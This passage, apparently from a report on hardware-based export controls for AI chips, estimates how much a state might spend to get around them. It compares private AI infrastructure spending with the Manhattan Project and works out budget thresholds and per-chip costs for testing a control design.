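Private companies now spend more on AI than governments spent on any of the past projects. The investment firm Bridgewater estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to TechRadar. After the companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion. The lower figure, for one year, is 18 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. It is about 2 per cent of American output, more than twice the Manhattan Project's total share, though the companies spend some of the money abroad.

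The spending could grow further. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the biggest models will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade if present growth continues. In an economic model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI says this result raises puzzles, so a designer shouldn't base a budget on it.

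If computing power is worth this much to private investors, a government cut off from it might pay more than earlier governments paid for bombs or mainframes. But investors are buying data centres that they expect to earn revenue, and they may be wrong about how much they will earn. An attacker's budget covers only the extra cost of making restricted chips usable, so it should be compared with a premium on the hardware, which is much smaller than the hardware's full price.

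Suppose a state wanted a tenth of what the four American companies are buying in 2026, or $65 billion worth. A $10 billion attack would add about 15 per cent to the price. If the state were willing to pay the 50 per cent premium that smugglers charged in 2025, it could spend about $32 billion on the attack, close to the cost of the Manhattan Project. The designer should therefore also test a design against a budget of $30 billion. For a state that needs a million chips and has no other way to get them, the larger budget raises the highest cost it could bear from $9,000 to $29,000 a chip.

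Where other routes exist, private spending may matter more through its effect on their cost. Companies that buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware compete with the attacker for smuggled chips, rented computing and factory capacity. If this competition doubled the extra cost of the other routes from $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, alteration would also have to cost twice as much to rule out an attack, $36,000 rather than $18,000, even if the attacker's budget stayed at $10 billion.
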